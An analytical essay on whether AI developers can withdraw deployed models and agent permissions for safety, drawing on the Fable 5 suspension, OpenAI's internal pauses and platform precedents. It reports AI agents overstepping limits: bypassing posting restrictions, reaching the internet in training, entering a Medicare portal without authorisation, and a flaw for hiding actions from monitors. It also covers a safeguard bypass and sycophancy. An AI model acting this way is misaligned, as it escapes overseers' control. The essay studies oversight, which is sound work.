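Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and cut off every customer three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. When the US government learned of the report, it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with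 fewer safeguards that was available only to a few trusted partners.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. In its first statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the company said it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers. Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5 under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch the model off for everyone.

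Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Developers who had already moved their software to Fable 5 presumably had to point it at an older model. Anthropic's account has no figures for how many customers did this or went to a competitor. Most can't have depended heavily on Fable 5, since they had only had it for three days.

The suspension lasted 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

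It isn't clear that switching off Fable 5 made anyone safer. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every one could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, anyone trying to do what the researchers did could have used a different model throughout the suspension.

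Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, the user is told and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8.

The case is strong evidence that an AI company can switch off its newest model for every customer within hours. It shows little about whether a company would do so willingly, because Anthropic had no choice. Losing a model also differs from losing a permission, since an agent can keep its permissions and run on another model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could presumably still edit customers' files during those weeks with an older model. Similarly, if OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra away from dots, they could still do everything they did before,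 though less well.

### The model OpenAI paused internally

OpenAI's long-horizon model, built to work alone for very long periods, is the best example of a small rollout stage exposing a problem. Staff were using the model under monitoring when it began to get around its restrictions.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, bypassing the restrictions that should have stopped it.

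OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that a competitor's AI model wrote. The leak seems to have been harmless, since it revealed only a useful training trick. If the model had posted a customer's contract instead, people would still have seen it before OpenAI closed the page.

After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and it added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model can continue.

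OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. An outside reviewer might have given a higher severity rating to one of the misses, a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

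OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. All four premises of the argument for iterative deployment held fairly well here: OpenAI noticed the problem, was able to stop the model, stopped it, and returned with something safer. But only OpenAI's own staff lost access, and they couldn't easily switch to another provider.

### Did the September pause affect customers?

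On 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access reached a public chatbot during a training run, and OpenAI stopped the run. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

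Inference means running a trained model to get output, which happens whenever a customer uses ChatGPT. Taken literally, the announcement could therefore have covered every customer whose agent was using a top model to operate a website or an app.

The pause almost certainly did not stop GPT-6 Astra from using tools for customers. Four days later, with the pause still on, OpenAI launched dots on Astra. Dots browse websites and work in apps, which they could not do without tools. OpenAI's later wording also suggests a narrower scope. When the pause ended, the company said it had resumed training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

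OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's count of 11 days must start from the incident on 20 September, because only six days passed between the announcement and the restart. OpenAI had said it would resume once it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). The teams of AI agents it used for this found several new ways out, which OpenAI then closed.

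OpenAI did not restore everything after the incident. It said it would not resume training the model involved. It also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Agents in training now practise on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify lifting it, but it hasn't said how good they must be.

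Live internet access during training is probably the clearest example of a permission that OpenAI withdrew from an agent for safety and kept withdrawn. No merchant or outside developer had built anything on it, and OpenAI's own researchers got a substitute.

### How long it took to stop the run

The 20 September incident also gives a rare measurement of OpenAI's reaction time. Its monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. The run stopped about two and a half hours after that.

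Detecting the problem and starting the review took 18 minutes out of roughly 2 hours 50 minutes, so most of the delay came after a person had begun looking at the problem. OpenAI explained that an automatic stop had failed and that staff were then unsure whether to shut down the run, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

In August, OpenAI had already written that its teams were expected to pause the activity if they could not conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. The staff took about five times that long. The rule very likely applied to this run, because it covered all tool-using training of models at or above the level of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

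Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, fixes part of this. Every research job must now get authorisation from a central system before its model can produce more output, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the job's own code. A monitoring system can send the stop request itself, according to Raj, and if Control Room breaks down, all the jobs stop. That should prevent another case in which an automatic stop doesn't happen.

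But OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the promised 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene". If two people spend two hours discussing whether an alert is serious, the run continues for two hours and 35 seconds.

The discussion could easily take longer for a public agent. While stopping a training run delays OpenAI's own research, stopping dots would interrupt many customers in the middle of their work, so whoever gave the order would have to be fairly sure it was justified. But a problem affecting thousands of customers would probably reach senior managers much sooner than an alert from one research job.

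### How long it took to find the Medicare case

Detection within fifteen minutes is close to the best case. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and private files. OpenAI found out on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

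| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI finds the incident | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the government | 10 September | 84 |

Australian officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data, and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments. So the harm seems to have been small. The delay is still worrying, because nobody can withdraw a permission over a problem they don't know about, and for the last 30 days of the delay OpenAI knew about the problem while the government did not.

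OpenAI expanded dots from Pro to Plus subscribers in 64 days. If a dot had done something similar on launch day, 29 September, and the same delays had followed, OpenAI would have learned of the problem on 22 November, ten days before the Plus release. The affected organisation would have heard on 22 December, almost three weeks after the release. If the problem had first appeared two weeks after launch, OpenAI would not have found it until after the Plus release.

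OpenAI has improved its monitoring since June. In August it extended the system to more of its models' tool use and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The September alert met that target. The Medicare delay may therefore reflect the old system more than the new one.

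There are reasons to be cautious about this. Mediafax reported that after the September incident, OpenAI looked back and found other cases of agents reaching outside services, some of which its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

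### Has OpenAI ever withdrawn a widely used permission for safety?

These cases suggest a claim: OpenAI has never, for safety reasons, withdrawn an agent permission that was on public release and had many integrators. One good counterexample would refute it. These are the closest candidates:

| Candidate | An agent permission? | On public release? | Many integrators? | For safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
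| Browse with Bing, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No, over paywalled text |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No, a version of a model | Yes | No | Largely |
| Agent and connector features, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Some | No, a technical fault |
| Instant Checkout, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | A few large ones | No, poor sales |
| Logins from the cloud browser, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Few, if any | No reason given |
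| Trusted Access for Cyber, summer 2026 | In part | No, vetted researchers only | No | Apparently |

OpenAI acted fastest in the GPT-4o case. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model far too flattering, including towards users with harmful ideas, and it began rolling the update back within days. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, so OpenAI was willing to reverse a very public change. But nobody had built a business on the flattery, and users got back the previous version, which most of them probably preferred.

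In October 2025 a fault left some Enterprise and Edu customers without ChatGPT's agent, its connections to other services and several other features for about 21 hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025). Other customers found features switched on that their administrators had switched off. OpenAI did not intend either change, but the outage shows that organisations can go without these permissions for a day, which would be useful to know in an emergency.

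OpenAI's Trusted Access programme gives vetted security researchers more freedom to use its models for cybersecurity. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that some researchers said their access had been revoked, but it gives no names or numbers and doesn't establish why. If this is right, OpenAI has withdrawn access from outside users during a safety scare, though from a small group that had it on special terms.

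OpenAI also restricted a public product in September 2026, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, explained that demand for Astra was using up OpenAI's computing capacity. The restriction was meant to protect the service for existing customers, not to address a danger. A company that had to limit a risky permission might well close it to new users before taking it from anyone who already had it.

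The claim is true only of permissions withdrawn entirely. If adding an approval step also counts as withdrawal, OpenAI's cloud browser is a partial counterexample, because it now needs approval before it visits a new website, probably for safety. The claim is also only about OpenAI. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 over a security concern when it was on public release with customers all over the world, though Fable 5 was a model and the government ordered the suspension.

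With those limits, the claim holds, but it is less damning than it sounds because "never" covers only one or two permissions over little more than a year. Acting in connected apps clearly meets the claim's conditions, with thousands of services available to dots. Instant Checkout might have met them if more merchants had joined. Logged-in browsing has many users but hardly any integrators, since websites mostly didn't have to build anything for it.

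OpenAI may not have met a hazard in connected apps that was bad enough to justify switching them off. It may have had suitable safeguards each time, as the approval settings and auto-review suggest. Or it may have been reluctant to upset the companies that had built plugins. The public evidence doesn't distinguish well between these explanations, and only the last would be a reason to doubt that OpenAI could withdraw permissions.

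### Isn't pausing before release the point?

A defender of iterative deployment could object that public rollbacks are the wrong thing to test for. If OpenAI catches problems while only its staff are using a model, it should rarely have to withdraw anything from the public. A long record of public rollbacks would suggest that the earlier stages were failing to catch problems.

OpenAI does seem to work this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In late September OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back from the last stage. The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI worried that it might do things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar",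 according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

OpenAI launched dots, its most powerful public agents, in the same week that it stopped its most capable models from using tools internally. The defender can explain this odd timing in the same way, because Astra had already passed OpenAI's review for release and the models still in training had not.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra makes the record look considerably better. OpenAI gave up a product launch, but no customer lost anything they already had. Stopping a model before launch is much better than withdrawing it after businesses have come to rely on it.

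The reply works best for problems that come from the model itself, such as a tendency to ignore instructions, because those can show up in a laboratory. Other problems come from the people and systems an agent encounters outside the laboratory, such as a criminal who hides instructions on a shop's web page or a plugin that responds unexpectedly. OpenAI's employees will encounter some of these problems but not all.

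Cutting off internet access during training probably widens this gap. It was a sensible response to agents that kept getting out, but models now train on a stored copy of the web and then work for customers on the live one. Live websites change, and some belong to people trying to trick the agent. OpenAI will learn about some of those tricks only after release.

Permissions also grow after a model has passed its review. The December release of dots gave existing agents to far more people and reduced how often they asked for permission again. If that was a mistake, it is too late to pause before release. OpenAI made the general point in July that testing has to be paired with "the ability to pause or roll back when needed".

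## Why withdrawal costs more once others have built on a permission

OpenAI has never had to withdraw a widely used agent permission from thousands of integrators, so nobody knows if it would. Instant Checkout had only about a dozen Shopify merchants and a few large partners when it ended. Withdrawing a permission has a one-off exit cost for OpenAI and its integrators, and this cost is higher when there are more integrators. A permission with more integrators probably also earns them more each month, so they lose more each month it is off.

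### What integrators and users lose

Suppose a travel company has built a ChatGPT plugin that lets agents change bookings. If OpenAI stops agents from doing this, the company has to remove the feature, warn its customers and perhaps hire people to answer the phone.

Model retirements give a rough idea of how much work it takes to adapt when a permission is withdrawn, though losing a model is usually easier. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 and several other models in its API to shut down on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that programs that still call these models will get an error. Most developers only need to change the model's name, but some also have to change settings. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working the same day.

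The replacement can also cost more to run. According to TecAdmin, the model OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, up from $0.25, and $5 per million of output, up from $2. A company that sends a billion tokens and receives 100 million each month would pay $1,500 a month instead of $450.

Google chose a gentler method for two of its Gemini models, planning to send requests for them to newer models automatically from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' code would keep working, though answers and prices might change. A company can't replace a withdrawn permission as easily, because if an agent may no longer pay bills, for example, nothing else it does is equivalent.

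Withdrawing a permission disrupts users' habits as well as removing a feature. Someone whose dot pays the electricity bill has to remember to pay it again, and may only find out about the change from a late fee. Even losing a familiar model upsets people. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, one user threatened to cancel a Pro subscription, and another called the model the only usable one for cybersecurity research, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). OpenAI kept to its plan, from which it stood to gain, since it said that retiring old models freed computing power for newer ones.

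If OpenAI withdraws a permission and users move to a competitor's agent with the same weakness, OpenAI loses their subscriptions and the harm continues through the competitor's agent.

### How much notice integrators can expect

OpenAI usually gives developers six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. It gave organisations only four days' notice before it switched off individual users' sync connections.

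European law may require more. The EU's platform-to-business regulation, Regulation 2019/1150, covers online services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers. A platform must give a business 30 days' notice before it stops serving that business altogether, and at least 15 days' notice before it changes its terms, or longer if businesses need more time to adapt.

One exception lets a platform change its terms without the usual notice to deal with an unforeseen and imminent danger from fraud, malware, data breaches or other cybersecurity risks. This would probably cover a wave of attacks through instructions hidden in web pages, but it is less clear that it would cover agents that kept making ordinary mistakes, such as ordering coats in the wrong size.

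The regulation is also written for businesses that have a contract with the platform. It might protect a company that sells through a ChatGPT plugin, but probably not a shop whose ordinary website an AI agent visits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so integrators may not be able to rely on it.

### A simple rule for when to withdraw

Withdrawing a permission is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs:

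r × h × T > L × T + n × k

Here h is the monthly harm from the permission, r is the share of that harm that withdrawal would prevent, and T is the number of months the permission would be off. L is the combined monthly profit that OpenAI and integrators lose, n is the number of integrators, and k is the one-off cost to each integrator.

Suppose the permission would be off for six months and each integrator would have to spend $20,000, perhaps a month or so of an engineer's time. These invented figures compare a new permission with a popular one:

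| | New permission | Popular permission |
|---|---|---|
| Integrators | 12 | 10,000 |
| Profit lost each month | $0.1m | $10m |
| Profit lost over six months | $0.6m | $60m |
| Integrators' one-off costs | $0.24m | $200m |
| Total cost | $0.84m | $260m |
| Preventable harm needed each month | $0.14m | about $43m |

The popular permission must cause about 310 times as much preventable harm as the new one before it is worth withdrawing. A hazard that costs users $5 million a month would easily justify withdrawing the new permission but not the popular one.

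But a popular permission is also likely to do more harm. In this example, it has 833 times as many integrators as when it was new. If harm grew in proportion, preventable harm would have risen from $0.14 million a month to about $117 million, far above the $43 million needed to justify withdrawal. So growth doesn't necessarily make withdrawal a worse idea. It does raise the cost of a false alarm from $0.84 million to $260 million, so managers will probably want stronger evidence before they act, and gathering it takes time.

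The length of a withdrawal also affects how much harm it must prevent to be justified. If integrators have to rebuild their products, preventable harm has to exceed $210 million for a one-month withdrawal, but only about $18 million a month for a two-year one. A short pause can still cost little if integrators believe the permission will come back and wait instead of rebuilding.

Competitors can lower r, the share of a permission's harm that withdrawal prevents. Suppose the permission does $100 million of harm a month and withdrawal would stop 90% of it at OpenAI. If none of that harm moves to a competitor, withdrawal prevents $90 million a month, and OpenAI should withdraw the permission. If 60% of it reappears at a competitor, withdrawal prevents only $36 million a month, which is not enough to justify withdrawing.

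### Notice lets the harm continue

The rule assumes that the permission ends at once. If OpenAI gives three months' notice, the harm continues for three of the six months.

Notice also saves money, because OpenAI and integrators keep their profits for longer and integrators can do the work more cheaply. If three months' notice halved each integrator's cost, withdrawing the popular permission would still be worthwhile only if it prevented about $43 million of harm a month. But the notice would also halve the benefit of withdrawal. At $50 million of preventable harm a month, the total gain to everyone would fall from $40 million with immediate withdrawal to $20 million with notice.

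The case for giving notice is stronger when it saves integrators more. If notice cut each integrator's cost by three quarters, to $5,000, it would be better than immediate withdrawal as long as preventable harm was below $60 million a month. Above that, OpenAI should end the permission immediately. OpenAI therefore should not set the same notice period for every case.

### Who pays for the harm

The rule includes everyone's losses, but OpenAI may consider only its own. Suppose it earns half of the $10 million monthly profit and pays none of the integrators' costs. If it bears 5% of the harm, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, it gains from withdrawing the permission only when preventable harm exceeds $100 million a month. If that harm is between $43 million and $100 million a month, OpenAI would keep a permission that it ought to end.

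If OpenAI bears 20% of the harm, the threshold drops to $25 million. OpenAI would then withdraw the permission too quickly, because it would ignore the $200 million that integrators have to spend. A company can therefore act too slowly for users or too quickly for developers, depending on how much of each group's losses it bears.

### Facebook and friends' data

Facebook withdrew a harmful permission from a very large number of developers, but it gave them so much notice that some of the worst harm happened before the permission ended.

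Facebook apps could once ask a user for information about the user's friends, even if those friends had not installed the app. On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced that it would end this permission. The change applied to new apps immediately, and existing apps had a year to adapt.

Facebook mostly kept to its timetable. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2018 that it had given 61 companies a one-time extension of less than six months. They included Nike, the delivery company UPS and the dating app Hinge.

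In mid-2014, during the notice year, a personality quiz by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan was still collecting data about users' friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 300,000 people had installed the quiz, but Facebook later estimated that it might have exposed the data of up to 87 million. Facebook ended the permission in 2015, but that couldn't retrieve the data already copied.

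If Facebook had ended every app's access to friends' profiles in April 2014, many harmless apps would have broken immediately. It could have reduced the danger with less disruption by letting existing apps keep working for a few months while limiting how many friends' profiles each could collect. It was right to refuse the permission to new apps straight away, since that stopped the number of apps that depended on it from growing.

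### Google and third-party cookies

Google spent more than five years planning to stop supporting third-party cookies in Chrome, its web browser, and then abandoned the plan. These cookies let advertising companies follow a person from one website to another. In January 2020 Google said it intended to phase them out within two years, but it postponed the change three times. In July 2024 it proposed giving users a choice instead, and in April 2025 it decided not to introduce a new prompt for that choice.

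Many publishers depended on these cookies. Google researchers reported in 2019 that disabling them cut the revenue of 500 large publishers by 52% on average. The privacy harm fell mainly on people browsing the web, so Google had little reason to remove the cookies quickly if it counted only its own losses.

Apple's Safari browser began blocking third-party cookies by default in March 2020, while Google was still planning to do so in Chrome. Apple had less to lose because it earned far less from advertising on other companies' websites. This suggests that the deployer's own income matters more than the number of integrators, but the comparison is imperfect because Chrome had many more users, so websites depended less on cookies in Safari.

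Unwillingness was part of the explanation, but Google also lost the power to remove the cookies on its own timetable. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority worried that removing them would strengthen Google's advertising business, because rivals would lose data while Google kept its own. In 2022 the authority accepted a legally binding promise from Google not to remove the cookies until the authority's concerns had been resolved.

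The companies that prepared early did badly because they spent money on Google's replacement tools, and in October 2025 Google said it would retire most of those as well.

### Meta and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

OpenAI was one of the companies that lost access in the WhatsApp case. People had been able to chat with ChatGPT in WhatsApp since December 2024. On 15 October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced new terms banning other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta's own assistant as the only one there, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026).

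Few integrators were affected, and they used the service for free, so Meta had little revenue to lose and could withdraw the permission cheaply until competition authorities intervened.

The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. Italy's authority had already acted, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Meta let the rivals back in March 2026 for a fee, then offered them a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The Commission thought the fee was high enough to amount to another ban.

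On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI chatbots within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp in Europe by July (Bug, *ChatGPT se vratio na WhatsApp*, 2026).

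Meta calls the order "regulatory overreach" and objects that some of the world's largest companies now get a paid service for free. Meta appealed in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May, and could still win.

Under EU competition law, withdrawing access can be riskier for a dominant company than never offering it. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that authorities can generally object to a first refusal of access only if competitors can't do without it, but can object more easily when the company takes away access it has already given. A dominant company therefore has a reason not to grant a permission it thinks it may need to end.

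This could affect OpenAI if authorities decided it dominated a market, a question the WhatsApp case doesn't address. A genuine safety problem would presumably be a better defence than Meta's arguments. Meta blamed technical pressures, among other things, and the Commission rejected this, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. OpenAI would be in a stronger position if it applied the same restriction to its own products. If it barred other companies' shopping plugins as too dangerous but kept its own, the authorities would have good reason to be suspicious.

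### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI gave Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, notice that it would end their contract, then postponed the cutoff and later reversed its decision. This is the closest OpenAI has come to testing whether it is willing to cut off a large partner.

Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and said it would not give Cursor any future models. It wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owned both companies.

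The reason was mainly distrust of a business partner and partly safety. OpenAI said it was newly accountable for making sure people used its upcoming model, Astra, within its terms.

Under the contract, OpenAI had only a limited period after the takeover to cancel, so it had to decide before it could see how SpaceX would treat its models. It gave the maximum notice the contract provided, 76 days.

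Cursor did not depend heavily on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at 5%. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* describes this as a share of customers, while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes it as a share of model traffic. Cursor also had an alternative in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose co-founder Tom Brown said the company would keep adding computing power for its Claude models in Cursor.

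Developers who wanted OpenAI's models had other options. They could install OpenAI's coding extension inside Cursor, or connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay OpenAI directly. Connecting their own accounts would have worked for chat and some agent tasks, but not for autocomplete, automations or agents running in the cloud.

These options made leaving easier, but they would also have made the withdrawal less effective. Some output from OpenAI's models would still have passed through Cursor, which would have been a problem if OpenAI feared that SpaceX would misuse it.

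On 12 November OpenAI extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections on how its models and their output could be used.

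Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic reports that TechCrunch suggested OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. Neither theory has been confirmed.

OpenAI may have been unwilling to go through with the withdrawal, even against a single partner that hardly needed the access. Or the threat may have worked, because SpaceX accepted conditions it might otherwise have refused. In that case, OpenAI corrected the problem by adding safeguards instead of ending access. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing what the safeguards are. Either way, the notice period gave both companies time to negotiate, which is useful in a contract dispute but would be dangerous if agents were leaking people's email in the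 meantime.

### Platforms that cut developers off and survived

The strongest evidence that dependence need not prevent withdrawal comes from platforms that treated developers much more harshly.

Twitter cut off popular third-party apps, including Tweetbot and Twitterrific, in January 2023 without warning. About a week later, it changed its developer rules to forbid such apps. Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for access to its data, and the charges took effect on 1 July. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated that he would have to pay about $20 million a year, so he closed it. Thousands of Reddit communities went private in protest. Reddit kept the charges and sold its shares to the public in March 2024.

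Both companies probably expected to gain from restricting access, because third-party apps generally didn't show Twitter's advertisements and Reddit wanted to be paid for its data. Developers bore most of the losses. These cases show that a platform can withdraw a permission over the objections of thousands of developers, but not that it will withdraw one that earns it money.

Facebook's conduct in 2018 is better evidence that a company can withdraw access from many integrators within weeks in response to a problem. The press revealed the scale of the Cambridge Analytica affair in mid-March. By early April, Facebook had restricted developers' access to data about events, groups and pages, and had begun shutting down an older Instagram service ahead of schedule. Some apps stopped working properly, and for a time many people couldn't log in to the dating app Tinder.

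Facebook had also known since 2015 that Kogan had passed on data. The difference in 2018 was that Facebook bore more of the harm itself, because users, investors and politicians were now angry with it. This fits the correction about who bears the harm. It also suggests that OpenAI would be willing to withdraw a popular permission after a public scandal, but might be much slower if only a few of its staff knew about the problem.

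OpenAI regularly discontinues products that developers use. For example, it scheduled Agent Builder, a tool for designing agents, to close on 30 November 2026. This record should make it less afraid of developers' complaints than a company that had never disappointed them.

### How to keep exit costs low

OpenAI could make a later withdrawal cheaper by limiting dependence before a problem appears. Each way of doing this has a price.

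OpenAI could let each integrator's approval expire after six months unless OpenAI renews it. With 10,000 integrators and an hour's work for each renewal, OpenAI would need about ten full-time reviewers. The bigger drawback would probably be that companies would decide not to build some products because they couldn't count on a renewal.

A cap on early integrators would keep n small while OpenAI looked for problems. If OpenAI admitted only 500 integrators and they and OpenAI earned $0.5 million a month from the permission, about $2.2 million of preventable harm a month would justify a six-month withdrawal. But a cap delays the benefits for everyone else and gives the chosen companies a head start. Dangers that appear only at scale can also go unnoticed.

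Agreed fallbacks reduce k. When Instant Checkout ended, Shopify merchants could send buyers to their own online shops, and orders still appeared in the same Shopify dashboard, according to Modern Retail. If every integrator of the popular permission had a fallback that cut its exit cost from $20,000 to $2,000, withdrawal would be justified at about $13 million of harm a month instead of about $43 million.

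Fallbacks cost money even if OpenAI never withdraws anything. If each of the 10,000 integrators spent $3,000 a year on keeping one ready, they would spend $30 million a year to save $180 million in the event of a withdrawal. On that saving alone, the fallbacks would be worth having only if the chance of a withdrawal was more than one in six each year. They would be worth more if they also led OpenAI to act sooner. But a fallback may not help if it has the same weakness as the original. For example, if hidden instructions can trick an agent through a plugin, they may also trick it on the company's website.

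The easiest measure is to warn integrators from the start that access may end and say what would end it. OpenAI already does something like this for preview models. A clear warning lets cautious companies limit what they build and gives the others less reason to complain later. But integrators stop believing warnings that aren't carried out. After Google postponed the end of third-party cookies several times, an advertising company had good reason to wait rather than prepare.

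Short planned outages make a warning more believable. In 2020 GitHub temporarily switched off password logins to its API twice before removing them for good. Developers who had missed the emails found out when their programs failed. OpenAI could also switch off a permission for an hour, after telling integrators the time in advance. This would annoy some customers, but it would show OpenAI who depended on the permission and whether their fallbacks worked.
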